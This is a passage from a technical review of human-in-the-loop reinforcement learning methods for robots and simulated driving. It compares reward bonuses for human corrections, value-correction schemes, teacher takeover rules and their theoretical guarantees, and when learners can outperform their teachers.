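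They confirmed the flaw in a grid of four squares, where an adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the DPBA learner never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. When they added the current potential back, the learner did find the best route, but good advice now made it slower than no advice because its value estimates lagged behind changes in the potential. Suppose the learner's estimate for A still reflects an average bonus of 0.1 from its early tries, while Φ(A) has since fallen to −0.5. The corrected value is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, well below the true 0.6. The more an adviser praises an action, the further its corrected value drops at first.

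Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task values alone. It learns Φ in the same way but uses it only to choose, by taking the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. This is close to Knox and Stone's action biasing, except that Φ also counts the advice the learner expects later. PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser, and it sped up learning with good advice in a larger grid and in balancing a pole. But Behboudian and colleagues let ξ fade over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, and someone who does not know the quality of the advice cannot make that choice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises this objection: a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and drop good advice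 too soon.

### Q-OIL: a bonus that stays with the correction

Most recent robot systems do not use potentials. Luo and colleagues rejected reward shaping for HIL-SERL because someone has to design it anew for each task, which takes time and is sometimes not feasible. Their reward comes from a program trained to recognise success in camera images, and is zero until the task is done. Until the robot first succeeds, it can therefore learn very little about the value of its actions from its own experience, and human corrections are an obvious source of extra information.

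Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) return to the plain bonus in *Q-OIL* and try to limit the damage it can do. They add a reward b to every step that a person controls, so that the robot explores what the person did. They describe the bonus as optimism about the person's action, and chose it over strict imitation after finding that people's corrections are often poor.

With a single critic, the bonus would spread backwards through temporal-difference learning and reward the mistake that made the person step in. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic minimises the average of

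(Q_task(s,a) − [r + γQ_task(s′,a′)])²

and the optimistic critic minimises the average of

(Q_opt(s,a) − [r + b × h + γQ_task(s′,a′)])²

Here h is 1 if a person controlled the step and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the robot's policy takes in the next state. The actor learns from the optimistic critic, but both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus.

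Suppose a robot is holding a peg above a hole. In state 1, it can line the peg up first or make the mistake of lowering it at once. If it lowers the peg at once, the peg jams (state 2), and a person takes over and frees it. Based on the task reward alone, freeing the peg has a value of 0.70, and the next action after lining up has a value of 0.80. Let b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and assume the robot's policy has already learned to free a jammed peg.

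| Action | One critic with the bonus | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2: free the peg | 0.70 + 0.5 = 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.5 = 1.20 |
| State 1: lower the peg at once | 0.99 × 1.20 = 1.19 | 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69 | 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69 |
| State 1: line it up first | 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With one critic, jamming the peg looks much better than lining it up, because jamming leads to a correction that earns a bonus. With two critics, the person's action still gets its 0.5, but jamming the peg is worth only 0.69, so the robot lines it up.

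The danger remains for a single critic even with a smaller bonus, because the critic adds up the bonus over a whole takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues set b to 0.025 in most of their experiments. At that value, if the person is in control for 20 steps, the bonuses come to about 0.46, almost as much as in the example. This is a milder form of the problem Peng and colleagues found when they rewarded every human-controlled step, which gave the car an incentive to drive badly.

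### Why the bonus fades

Q-OIL has no schedule for reducing the bonus, but Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades without one. The critics train on uniform samples from the replay buffer, so as interventions become rare, a shrinking share of the data carries a bonus, and the optimistic critic approaches the task critic.

In the two-action example, suppose a person keeps correcting B to A, and b is 0.5. The optimistic value of A is 1.1, so the robot starts picking A by itself. These new tries earn a reward of 0.6 with no bonus, so they dilute the bonus from the person's corrections. If a share h of the stored tries of A came from the person, the average target for A is 0.6 + 0.5h. Once h falls below 0.8, A's value drops below B's value of 1.0 and the robot returns to B. But if only the person ever takes an action in some state, its target there always includes the full bonus,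 however rarely it comes up. And if the person overrides B each time the robot returns to it, each correction adds a new bonus. The argument therefore works for a teacher who gradually stops intervening, and less well for one who never accepts the better action.

The second source of guidance in Q-OIL does not fade at all. The actor maximises

average of Q_opt(s,a) under π + 0.1 × average of ln π(human action)

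The second term is ordinary imitation of the recorded corrections, with a fixed weight. It mildly constrains the policy, so Q-OIL belongs to both families.

### What the bonus contributes

Setting the bonus b to zero turns Q-OIL into a method that Teegavarapu and colleagues call BC+RL, which keeps the task reward and the imitation term, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the bonus. On three simulated tasks in which a robot arm lifts or places objects, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. When the experimenters merged the two critics into one, success fell as the bonus grew. In a 20 × 20 grid, the single critic raised the values of all the squares the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck before reaching the goal.

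The teacher in those tests was a program that stepped in when progress stalled. Four people then supervised 48 training runs, covering two of the simulated tasks and six methods. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the methods it was compared with. HIL-SERL and RLIF learned almost nothing in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. The imitation term made learning faster and steadier on the longer task, so some of Q-OIL's success there came from the policy constraint.

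One person trained each method on a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, with nearly 30% less human effort. HIL-SERL again failed to learn in the short training time, but this is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because Luo and colleagues usually trained it for 1 to 2.5 hours before it reached near-perfect success.

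The hardest tests used a two-armed robot. In one task it had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. In the other it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour at least half of the beans into a beaker. Teegavarapu and colleagues started from a large pre-trained robot model, fine-tuned it on 25 demonstrations per task and froze it. Q-OIL and BC+RL each trained a small network that adjusted the model's movements.

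| Task | Trials per method | Success: BC+RL | Success: Q-OIL | Human-controlled steps: BC+RL | Human-controlled steps: Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into backpack | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the first half of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. They differed in the second half, where the robot had to do something delicate that it rarely managed by chance. A bonus that sends the robot back to the person's solution is most useful there. The backpack result is too large to be due to luck in the trials, but the coffee result, 7 successes against 3, could easily be luck. For both tasks, the table compares single training runs, and another run might have gone differently.

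### PACT: credit after a rescue

Q-OIL keeps its own bonus from raising the estimated value of the robot's mistakes, but the task reward can still raise it. Suppose a robot drifts off course, and a person takes over and completes the task 12 steps after the first bad move. The attempt is recorded as a success, and with γ = 0.98, the bad move is credited with 0.98¹² = 0.78 of that success's full value.

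Temporal-difference learning can have this problem too, even though its target uses the action the robot itself would take next, and the robot would have failed. Because the person took over before the robot failed, the critic has no data on what the robot's action would have led to. It estimates that action's value from similar actions, including the person's, which ended in success. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that the inflated values then lead the actor to repeat its mistakes. Their method, PACT, lowers the targets for the steps that led to the rescue.

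PACT first has to find those steps. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. Its labels assume steady progress, so the state halfway through a demonstration counts as 0.5. When a person has rescued an attempt, PACT starts the bad segment where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, for instance from 0.50 to 0.44. The segment ends when the estimate rises for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover if the estimate never recovers.

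Next, PACT asks how badly the critic misjudges the takeover itself. In the state where the person stepped in, it calculates

G = max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

If the critic already prefers the person's action, G is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, PACT subtracts part of G from the target of each step in the bad segment:

corrected target = r + γQ(s′,a′) − w × G

The weight w rises from 0.05 at the start of the segment to 0.22 halfway through and 1 at the end, because the last steps before a takeover are the most likely to have caused it. If the critic gives the robot's action a value of 0.80 and the person's 0.60, G is 0.20, and the targets fall by 0.01 at the start of the segment, 0.045 in the middle and 0.20 at the end.

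This correction has two limits. If the critic overrates both actions equally, G is zero and the inflated values remain. If the person replaced a good action with a worse one, the gap in their values is real, but PACT treats it as the critic's error and lowers the targets. Liu and colleagues say the correction gives the right direction for a value but not a precise figure. Luo and colleagues add in *ReF-HIL* that human actions can stay undervalued under such a ranking, so their method also learns a separate value reference from successful human experience.

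PACT also changes the actor directly, using an extra loss that pulls the policy towards the person's first action in each takeover and away from the action the robot would have taken. Like Q-OIL, PACT combines changes to the values with a constraint on the policy.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a real robot arm, using the same networks and settings for both. The tasks were pressing down a toaster's lever, fitting a block into a shape board, picking a toy banana from a plate, putting an eggplant on a plate, and moving a part from one peg to another.

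| Task | Success: HIL-SERL | Success: PACT | Intervention rate: HIL-SERL | Intervention rate: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press lever | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Fit block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Pick banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Place eggplant | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| Move part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

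Average training time also fell from 81 minutes to 63. The gain was largest on the last task, which has the most stages and so the most chances for a rescue to hide an earlier mistake.

A test on the block task compared PACT with versions missing one of its two parts. After 30 minutes of training, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the corrected targets and 80% without the extra actor loss. Removing the corrected targets reduced success more, but removing the actor loss raised the intervention rate more, from 32.5% to 45.0%. The test covered only one task and a short training time, but evidence on how much each route contributes within a single system is rare.

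Liu and colleagues also checked whether PACT corrected the right steps and by the right amount. In the segments it flagged, the arm's direction differed from the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere, so the progress network found poor movements. HIL-SERL's critic valued the flagged steps at 0.02 to 0.11 more than the discounted reward that followed, while PACT's critic valued them at 0.04 to 0.15 less. On four of the five tasks, PACT's values were further from that reward than HIL-SERL's. But the reward includes the effect of the person's rescue, so it overstates what the robot would earn on its own. Values below it may be more accurate, but the comparison doesn't show how far below they should be.

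The progress network is the fragile part because it relies on a good attempt moving steadily forward. Tasks that require backing up or repeating a movement can cause it to make errors, and any error in the segment directly affects the value estimates.

### Max-Q selective imitation: learning from recorded returns

A third method accepts the credit that PACT removes. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, train the critic on what actually happened after each action, whoever was in control. After an episode, they compute the discounted sum R of all the rewards that followed each step, and the critic minimises the average of

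(Q(s,a) − R)²

In the full version, the action a is a short sequence of movements instead of a single one. The target contains no estimate of the next state's value, so a success affects the value estimate for every step of the episode in the same update, while temporal-difference learning passes it back one step at a time. When a person's correction leads to success, the critic's estimate for that correction also reflects the success immediately.

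For each state it draws from the buffer, the actor then compares the recorded action with the one its policy would take now, and imitates whichever the critic rates higher. When the policy's own action is rated higher, the policy already matches its target and does not change, so the pull towards the teacher disappears in those states without a penalty weight or a schedule.

In the two-action example, a buffer with nine records of A and one of B is enough to move the policy to B. The critic learns values of 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B. Each time the record of B is sampled, a policy that picks A moves towards B, and the records of A cannot move it back. However, the rule can only choose between actions that somebody has tried or that the policy already prefers. The robot can only find a better action by chance while exploring.

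Wang and Wang tested the methods on two simulated assembly tasks and one real task, in which an arm picked up a USB plug and inserted it into a computer's motherboard. The table gives each method's best success rate and the training time needed to reach it.

| Task | Max-Q with movement sequences | Max-Q with single movements | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert peg (simulated) | 99% in 0.3 hours | 96% in 0.7 hours | 100% in 3.2 hours |
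| Square assembly (simulated) | 99% in 0.4 hours | 96% in 0.8 hours | 100% in 3.9 hours |
| Insert USB plug (real) | 99% in 0.5 hours | 96% in 1 hour | 100% in 5 hours |

The differences in training time are large, but their cause is unclear. Max-Q differs from HIL-SERL in its critic, its actor and, in the faster version, its use of movement sequences. Wang and Wang list experiments that would separate the effects of these differences but report none of them. In the simulated tasks, they also measured Max-Q's time from its first saved version but counted all of HIL-SERL's training time. HIL-SERL took 5 hours on the USB plug, at least twice as long as Luo and colleagues needed for almost all of their own tasks.

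Luo and colleagues point out in *ReF-HIL* that recorded returns also worsen the problem of bad moves getting credit for a rescue. In the earlier example, the robot's bad move has a recorded return of 0.78. On another attempt, the robot makes a good move in the same state but fumbles later with nobody helping, so the good move gets a return of zero. The critic now gives the bad move a higher value, and the actor imitates it. Max-Q does not record who was in control, so it treats a rescue like the robot's own success. More attempts will correct the error once the robot can finish the task from the good state by itself. Until then, if the teacher rescues every failure, the critic will give high values to the moves that led to those failures.

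## Deciding when the teacher takes over: different actions or worse expected results

How often a teacher takes over from the learner depends on how the teacher decides to step in. A human teacher can use judgement, but when the teacher is a program, its designer has to specify a rule, which can compare either actions or values. The choice of rule matters because the learner gets no experience of an action that the teacher always blocks.

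### Two rules and a slow car

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compared actions. In their method, EGPO, a teacher program supervises a simulated car and takes over when

π_teacher(a|s) < η

Here a is the action the learner is about to take, and η is a threshold. The teacher steps in if it would rarely take a itself.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compared values instead. In their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), the teacher takes over when

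V_teacher(s) − average of Q_teacher(s,a) under π_learner > ε

Q_teacher(s,a) is the expected total reward if the car takes action a in state s and the teacher drives from then on. V_teacher(s) is the expected total reward if the teacher drives from state s onward. The teacher steps in only if Q_teacher(s,a) for the learner's chosen action is more than ε points below V_teacher(s).

Xue and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, but the cautious teacher would stay behind. Suppose the teacher would pull out only 1% of the time and η is 0.05. Under EGPO's rule, the teacher takes over at every attempt, so the car never overtakes. Now suppose ε is 1.2 and, by the teacher's estimates, staying behind is worth 50 points and pulling out is worth 49.5. Under the value rule, the learner keeps control because the difference of 0.5 points is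 less than ε.

Q_teacher gives pulling out a slightly lower value here because it assumes that the teacher drives after the first action, and this teacher would drop back into its lane. The value rule lets the learner try because one step towards overtaking lowers the expected return only slightly, even though the rule does not identify overtaking as better. It repeats the comparison at every later step. If ε were zero, the teacher would block the first move.

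The problem does not arise if the episode ends after one action, as in the earlier two-action example. There, the value rule would never block B, because B is worth 1.0 and the teacher averages 0.64, whereas EGPO's rule would block B at any η above 0.1.

A rule can also use values and still block good actions. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, introduced Importance Advising, in which the teacher gives advice when

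max Q_teacher(s,a) − min Q_teacher(s,a) ≥ t

Torrey and Taylor designed Importance Advising for teachers who can give only a limited amount of advice. The teacher steps in when the choice of action matters, such as when the best action in a state is worth 80 and the worst is worth 10, even if the learner was about to pick the best one. Their Mistake Correcting rule saves advice by also checking whether the learner's announced action differs from the teacher's. In Pac-Man, with a limit of 1,000 pieces of advice, Mistake Correcting consistently led to faster learning than Importance Advising. But it treats every difference as a mistake, so a cautious teacher would still prevent overtaking wherever the choice seemed important.

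### The guarantees

Xue and colleagues proved a theorem for each type of rule. Both concern the mixed policy, the combination of learner and teacher that controls the car during training. If J is the expected discounted reward of an episode, then under the value rule

J_mixed ≥ J_teacher − ε/(1 − γ)

The proof adds up how much better or worse each action of the mixed policy is than what the teacher would do, measured by the teacher's values. When the teacher is in control, the difference averages zero. When the learner is in control, it is at worst −ε, because otherwise the teacher would have taken over. The total loss is therefore at most ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is ε/(1 − γ). The proof doesn't limit how much the mixed policy can outperform the teacher.

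For the action rule, they analysed a variant of EGPO's test. The teacher takes over when the learner gives too little probability to the teacher's actions:

average of ln π_learner(a|s) under π_teacher < c

Wherever the learner keeps control, this limits the KL divergence from teacher to learner to some number K. If R_max is the largest reward for a single step, then

|J_mixed − J_teacher| ≤ √(2K) × R_max/(1 − γ)²

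Both formulas leave out a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the gap as the teacher controls more of the training. (The published theorem writes K as the teacher's entropy, a measure of its randomness, minus c. The entropy should have a minus sign, so with c fixed, a more random teacher makes the gap smaller, not larger as Xue and colleagues conclude.)

With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. Xue and colleagues conclude that the value rule has the better guarantee. They interpret the second theorem as also limiting how much the mixed policy can outperform its teacher under the action rule.

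### Problems with the comparison

The thresholds are in different units. K measures a difference between probabilities at one step. A different action at that step can change every later state, which can reduce future reward by up to R_max/(1 − γ). Adding up these losses over all steps multiplies the bound by a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). Since ε is already a loss of total future reward, its bound has only the factor from adding over steps. If a designer set ε to a fixed share of the largest possible total, say 1% of R_max/(1 − γ), the gap under the value rule would also grow with 1/(1 − γ)².

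Both guarantees are weak at realistic settings. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy's return can exceed 100. The value guarantee then rules out some returns only if ε is below 1. The action guarantee does so only if the difference between the mixed policy's action probabilities and the teacher's, summed over all actions, averages less than 0.01. If the difference is larger, the guarantee's upper bound may exceed the best achievable return. The overtaking example therefore explains better than the theorem why an action rule can hold a learner back.

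In their driving experiments, Xue and colleagues set ε to 1.2, which allows the mixed policy to earn 120 points less than the teacher. In Peng and colleagues' EGPO tests, a strong teacher in the same simulator earned only about 392 points per episode, even without discounting.

The safety guarantee for TS2C has a further gap. It treats each crash as a loss of u points and limits the expected discounted number of crashes to

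C_mixed ≤ C_teacher + ε/(u(1 − γ)) + (J_mixed − J_teacher)/u

Here J leaves out the crash penalties. The last term allows more crashes if the mixed policy earns more reward. With u = 1, a car that gains 20 points by driving faster could have 20 more crashes without violating the limit.

More importantly, the theorems do not limit what the learner can learn. An off-policy learner can still discover the value of an action that the mixed policy rarely takes, like B in the two-action example. The mixed policy can also perform well even when the learner is useless on its own. When Peng and colleagues removed EGPO's limit on takeovers, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, so the teacher had to take over almost constantly. When tested alone, the learner never reached its destination.

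Xue and colleagues do give a bound for the learner on its own, in an appendix:

J* − J_learner ≤ w × D × R_max/(1 − γ)² + (J* − J_mixed)

J* is the best possible score, D is the average difference between the teacher's and the learner's action probabilities, and w is the takeover rate, weighted towards states where the two differ most. The squared factor appears again, whichever rule the teacher uses. With w = 0.05, D = 0.5 and rewards of at most 1, the first term is 250, although no policy can score more than 100. This term shrinks to zero as takeovers stop, so reducing takeovers matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

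Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved a more useful result about the learner alone. In their method, a backup policy takes over when the learner's action would raise the estimated risk of failure too far above the backup policy's own. The learner treats the takeover as the end of the episode and receives a penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error in solving the modified task. P is the probability, discounted over time, that the best policy would trigger a takeover. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100. Without that error, the shortfall is at most 20 when P = 0.1, but the bound reaches 100 when P = 0.5 and so guarantees nothing. An overcautious backup policy therefore weakens the guarantee to the extent that it would override the best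 policy. Because the takeover rule compares only risks, it would allow the car to overtake whenever doing so was safe.

### How TS2C works

TS2C first has the teacher drive for 50,000 steps, with random noise added to its actions so that the car visits more states. Ten neural networks then learn Q_teacher from these steps by temporal-difference updates. Because the networks start from different random weights, their estimates tend to differ more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

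Then the learner starts to drive. At each step, the program averages the ten networks' estimates of how much the learner's choice would lower the expected return. The teacher takes over if this average exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of the estimates for the learner's choice exceeds 2.5. The second condition protects the car in states where the value estimates are unreliable. Xue and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep the teacher in control of fewer than 5% of steps.

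The learner has a separate critic, whose target (leaving out a bonus for varied actions) is

r − λ × h′ + γQ(s′,a′)

Here h′ is 1 if the teacher takes over in the next state and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. The penalty is like RLIF's, but TS2C combines it with a task reward. The next action a′ comes from the mixed policy, so the critic's estimates include the teacher's future help. Bad actions therefore get credit for later rescues, which is the problem PACT is meant to correct, and the penalty offsets only part of this credit. The actor maximises the critic's values with no penalty for differing from the teacher.

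### Strong, medium and weak teachers

Xue and colleagues trained a driving policy with PPO in the MetaDrive simulator and saved it at three stages of training as strong, medium and weak teachers. They trained learners on 100 scenes and tested them on 50 others, with four runs per method. TS2C performed similarly with every teacher within 200,000 steps, and outperformed the imperfect ones. With the medium and weak teachers, EGPO and Importance Advising did much worse. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures during training.

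This test used a modified version of Importance Advising. Steering is continuous, so Xue and colleagues sampled ten actions from the teacher's own policy and measured the range of their values. A sample from a cautious teacher might not include overtaking.

EGPO differs from TS2C in more than its takeover rule. During takeovers, it raises the critic's values for the teacher's actions and lowers them for the learner's. It also sets a limit of 20 takeovers per episode, which it enforces with an adjustable penalty. A more controlled test of the takeover rule replaced TS2C's value rule with an action rule and kept the rest of the method. This version performed poorly, which is the best evidence that the choice of rule matters.

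It is less clear how much TS2C benefits from the teacher. If the teacher controls fewer than 5% of steps, its quality may matter little simply because the learner acts without it most of the time. TS2C learned faster and more safely than SAC, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it builds on, which was trained without a teacher. But TS2C's replay buffer also contained the teacher's 50,000 warm-up steps, and none of the tests left them out.

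Comparing actions works well when the teacher is strong. In Peng and colleagues' own tests of EGPO, the teacher reached its destination in 86% of unseen scenes. The table shows how often learners reached theirs after about 200,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Version of EGPO | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85% |
| No adjustment of values during takeovers | 80% |
| No task reward | 79% |
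| Takeover when too close to a vehicle or the road's edge | 57% |
| No limit on takeovers | 0% |

The learner crashed 0.56 times per test episode, compared with 1.26 for the teacher. Learners whose teachers succeeded only 60% or 30% of the time crashed more in training and earned less reward.

EGPO also beat TS2C on Pendulum, one of three simulated control tasks outside driving. Xue and colleagues point out that the learner's action there is a single number and the best action is close to the teacher's. A rule that keeps the learner near the teacher then does little harm and gives useful guidance. On Hopper and Walker, where the learner controls several joints and the best actions are further from the teacher's, EGPO struggled while TS2C did better than SAC.

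EGPO's performance also depends on how random the teacher's actions are, regardless of how good the teacher is. It did very badly with a driving teacher trained by SAC, whose actions varied less than those of the PPO teacher. Such a teacher gives almost no probability to any action except its most likely one, so it rejected most of the learner's actions. TS2C uses only the value of the teacher's actions and worked with both teachers.

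### Newer triggers for a takeover

Recent methods have added other reasons for the teacher to step in. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the teacher take over when the current safety cost exceeds a threshold. This cost rises when a car gets too close to others for its speed. The threshold adapts to the learner's recent safety record, so the teacher withdraws as the learner improves. In simulated lane changes, this method had 75% fewer crashes and drove 6.9% faster than a version of PPO with a safety constraint. However, the takeover rule accounts for only part of the improvement, because the teacher also influenced the learner's value estimates and the weight of its training data.

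In Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, the trigger is the learner's own uncertainty. The teacher, a large model that interprets images and text, acts when

−(sum of π_learner(a|s) × ln π_learner(a|s)) / ln(number of actions) > ν

The left side is 0 when the learner is certain of its choice and 1 when all actions are equally likely. In several small visual tasks, the learner did better than PPO alone, and in some it also outperformed its teacher. Under this rule, a confident learner could overtake without interference, but it could also drive into a wall. Bonetta and colleagues warn that a policy can become confident while still performing poorly.

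Researchers who train language models to act over many turns face the same choice. *DTDD* (2026) triggers takeovers when learner and teacher diverge. In 19 of 23 comparisons, the results fitted a pattern in which takeovers helped most where the learner would otherwise have kept performing well below its teacher. In a simulated online shop, where the teacher was worse than the learner, takeovers led training in the wrong direction. Too many takeovers could also hurt by replacing the learner's own experience.

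*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a learner who disagrees with the teacher may have chosen a harmless alternative, and that a teacher who shares the learner's error will not disagree. One method in the survey instead lets the learner continue after a proposed teacher correction, compares paired continuations, and keeps only the corrections that pass this comparison. The comparison takes extra computation and still relies on the teacher's preferences.

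*UOPD* (2026) proves that the gain from takeovers depends on how much better the teacher's actions are than the learner's actions they replace, assuming the learner is in control afterwards. TS2C's values instead assume that the teacher stays in control. If the learner can finish overtaking, pulling out may be worth far more than TS2C's estimate, and a takeover at that moment lowers the reward.

### When the teacher is a person

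The teachers in the TS2C experiments were trained programs, and the simulator supplied the rewards. With a person as the teacher, EGPO's rule would need a reference policy fitted to the person's driving. TS2C's rule would need value estimates for the person, which require a task reward and a lot of data. The 50,000-step warm-up would take a person 75 minutes at the pace of the PVP experiments, about 40,000 steps an hour. Random noise would be added to the controls throughout, which is possible in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

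In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a group of value networks can learn to estimate the value of driving actions either from a person's continuous driving during a warm-up or from an expert program trained beforehand in a more restricted environment. The system then compares the person's action with one from a physics-based driving model and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value. It can therefore overrule the person as well as the learner.

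Without a task reward, designers tend to resort to comparing actions. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a value function to predict when a person would intervene, so that the person need not watch all the time. The learner asks for help when the prediction is high. But the training labels still depend on comparing actions, with −1 for the teacher's action and +1 for any learner's action too far from it. A good overtaking manoeuvre would therefore count as a reason to ask for help if the teacher would have stayed behind.

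A person who supervises directly decides when to take over without using either formula. In a small EGPO trial, one person watched a car learn to drive on a single map and took over when they thought it necessary. The car succeeded in 90% of tests after 15,000 steps, while SAC with a safety constraint needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%. The trial shows that EGPO can learn from a person's takeovers, but it does not test the rule for triggering them.

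Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when people actually intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. Using values from a well-trained policy, the researchers compared the robot's proposed action with the best one. The ratio of the two values was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened, so a single bad action did not explain the takeovers. People tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. A better description of their behaviour is therefore

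V*(s_now) − V*(s_k steps ago) < δ

where V* is the value of a state under the well-trained policy. When this condition holds, the simulated person intervenes with one probability, and otherwise with another.

Behind the slow car, a person following this rule might leave the learner alone at first, then take over because it had been stuck there too long. A simulated teacher based on this rule ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did. A rule that compared the values of single actions, as RLIF's simulated experts did, matched the human ranking less closely. The test was small, and Teegavarapu and colleagues had tuned k and δ on human data, but the result suggests that experiments with either of the usual rules may favour methods that work less well with people.

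## When the learner can do better than its teacher

Most designers hope that the learner will eventually outperform its teacher. That can mean completing the task more often, completing it faster or earning more reward. The comparison may be with the human teacher or only with a model fitted to the teacher's recorded actions. A learner may meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

### What "better" means

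The most direct test gives the teacher and the learner the same task and the same amount of time. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into place. They fitted a policy to a skilled operator's demonstrations and then improved it by reinforcement learning. In the same amount of time, the robot completed 20 successful trials, the operator 17 and a beginner 13. In tabletop bowling, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts and human players in 14 of 25.

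The operators controlled the robot remotely, which adds delays and encourages slow, cautious movements. A robot that beats its operator may therefore still be slower than a person working by hand. The reward also encouraged speed, because the robot lost reward at every step with the block out of place. Lei and colleagues subtracted a small amount of reward at every step on most of their other tasks for the same purpose, since a learner with neither such a penalty nor a discount factor gains nothing by finishing early.

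*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) distinguishes beating the average demonstration from beating the best one. If a person succeeds in five of ten demonstrations, a learner that reliably reproduces the successes scores twice the person's average while doing only what the person already did. This consistency is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a better way to do the task.

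Many robot experiments make a weaker comparison, between the learner and a model of the teacher. *Res-HIL* starts from a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and learns a correction to add to each of its actions. The corrected policy had a higher success rate than the frozen one on all five tasks, including 100% versus 36% on peg insertion and 88% versus 46% on cable routing with two cameras. It also beat policies cloned from 100 demonstrations on every task. But the cloned policies often failed at tasks that people had demonstrated, so these results show that the robot corrected errors of imitation, not that it surpassed the people.

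The definition of success can also change the ranking. In one *Res-HIL* task, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. HIL-SERL took 2.0 seconds per successful attempt and *Res-HIL* took 6.0, but HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. HIL-SERL's success rate was 100% if those attempts count as successes and 84% if they count as failures. *Res-HIL* succeeded in 100% of attempts even when pushing the lid straight through counted as a failure.

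Few of the methods described so far have been compared directly with people. SiLRI's robot was faster than its human operators at two tasks, but PVP's cars crashed more often than the people who had supervised them.

### Improving on the teacher's own values

A learner can outperform its teacher without knowing anything about the best policy if it knows Q_teacher, the value of taking an action and letting the teacher act from then on. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q_teacher is at least as good as the teacher in every state.

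In the proof, the learner hands over to the teacher after some number of steps. The teacher's expected reward in a state, V_teacher(s), is the average of Q_teacher(s,a) over the actions the teacher might take there. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a learner that takes the action with the highest Q_teacher and then hands over does at least as well as the teacher alone. The same argument applies at each later state, so delaying the handover by another step never lowers the expected total. As the delay grows, discounting shrinks the teacher's contribution towards zero, leaving only the learner's own expected reward.

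The size of the gain follows from the same argument:

J_learner − J_teacher = expected sum of γᵗ × [Q_teacher(sₜ,aₜ) − V_teacher(sₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps of the learner's own attempts. In the two-action example, the learner picks B every time, and the only term is 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36.

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) extends the result to several imperfect teachers. In each state, the learner picks the action with the highest expected return if the teacher with the highest value in the next state were to finish the task. This policy is at least as good as every teacher in every state. In one of the paper's examples, two teachers earn the same poor return, so choosing the better teacher overall would gain nothing, but switching between them is the best possible policy.

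One round of improvement can still leave the learner well short of the best policy. Suppose the two-action example has an earlier step, where the teacher can either stop and collect 0.70 or go on to the choice between A and B. The teacher stops half the time, so it averages 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.67. Under the teacher's values, going on is worth only 0.64, because the teacher usually picks A next. A learner that follows those values stops and collects 0.70. It beats the teacher, but it could have earned 1.0 by going on and picking B. TS2C's values for overtaking are too low for the same reason.

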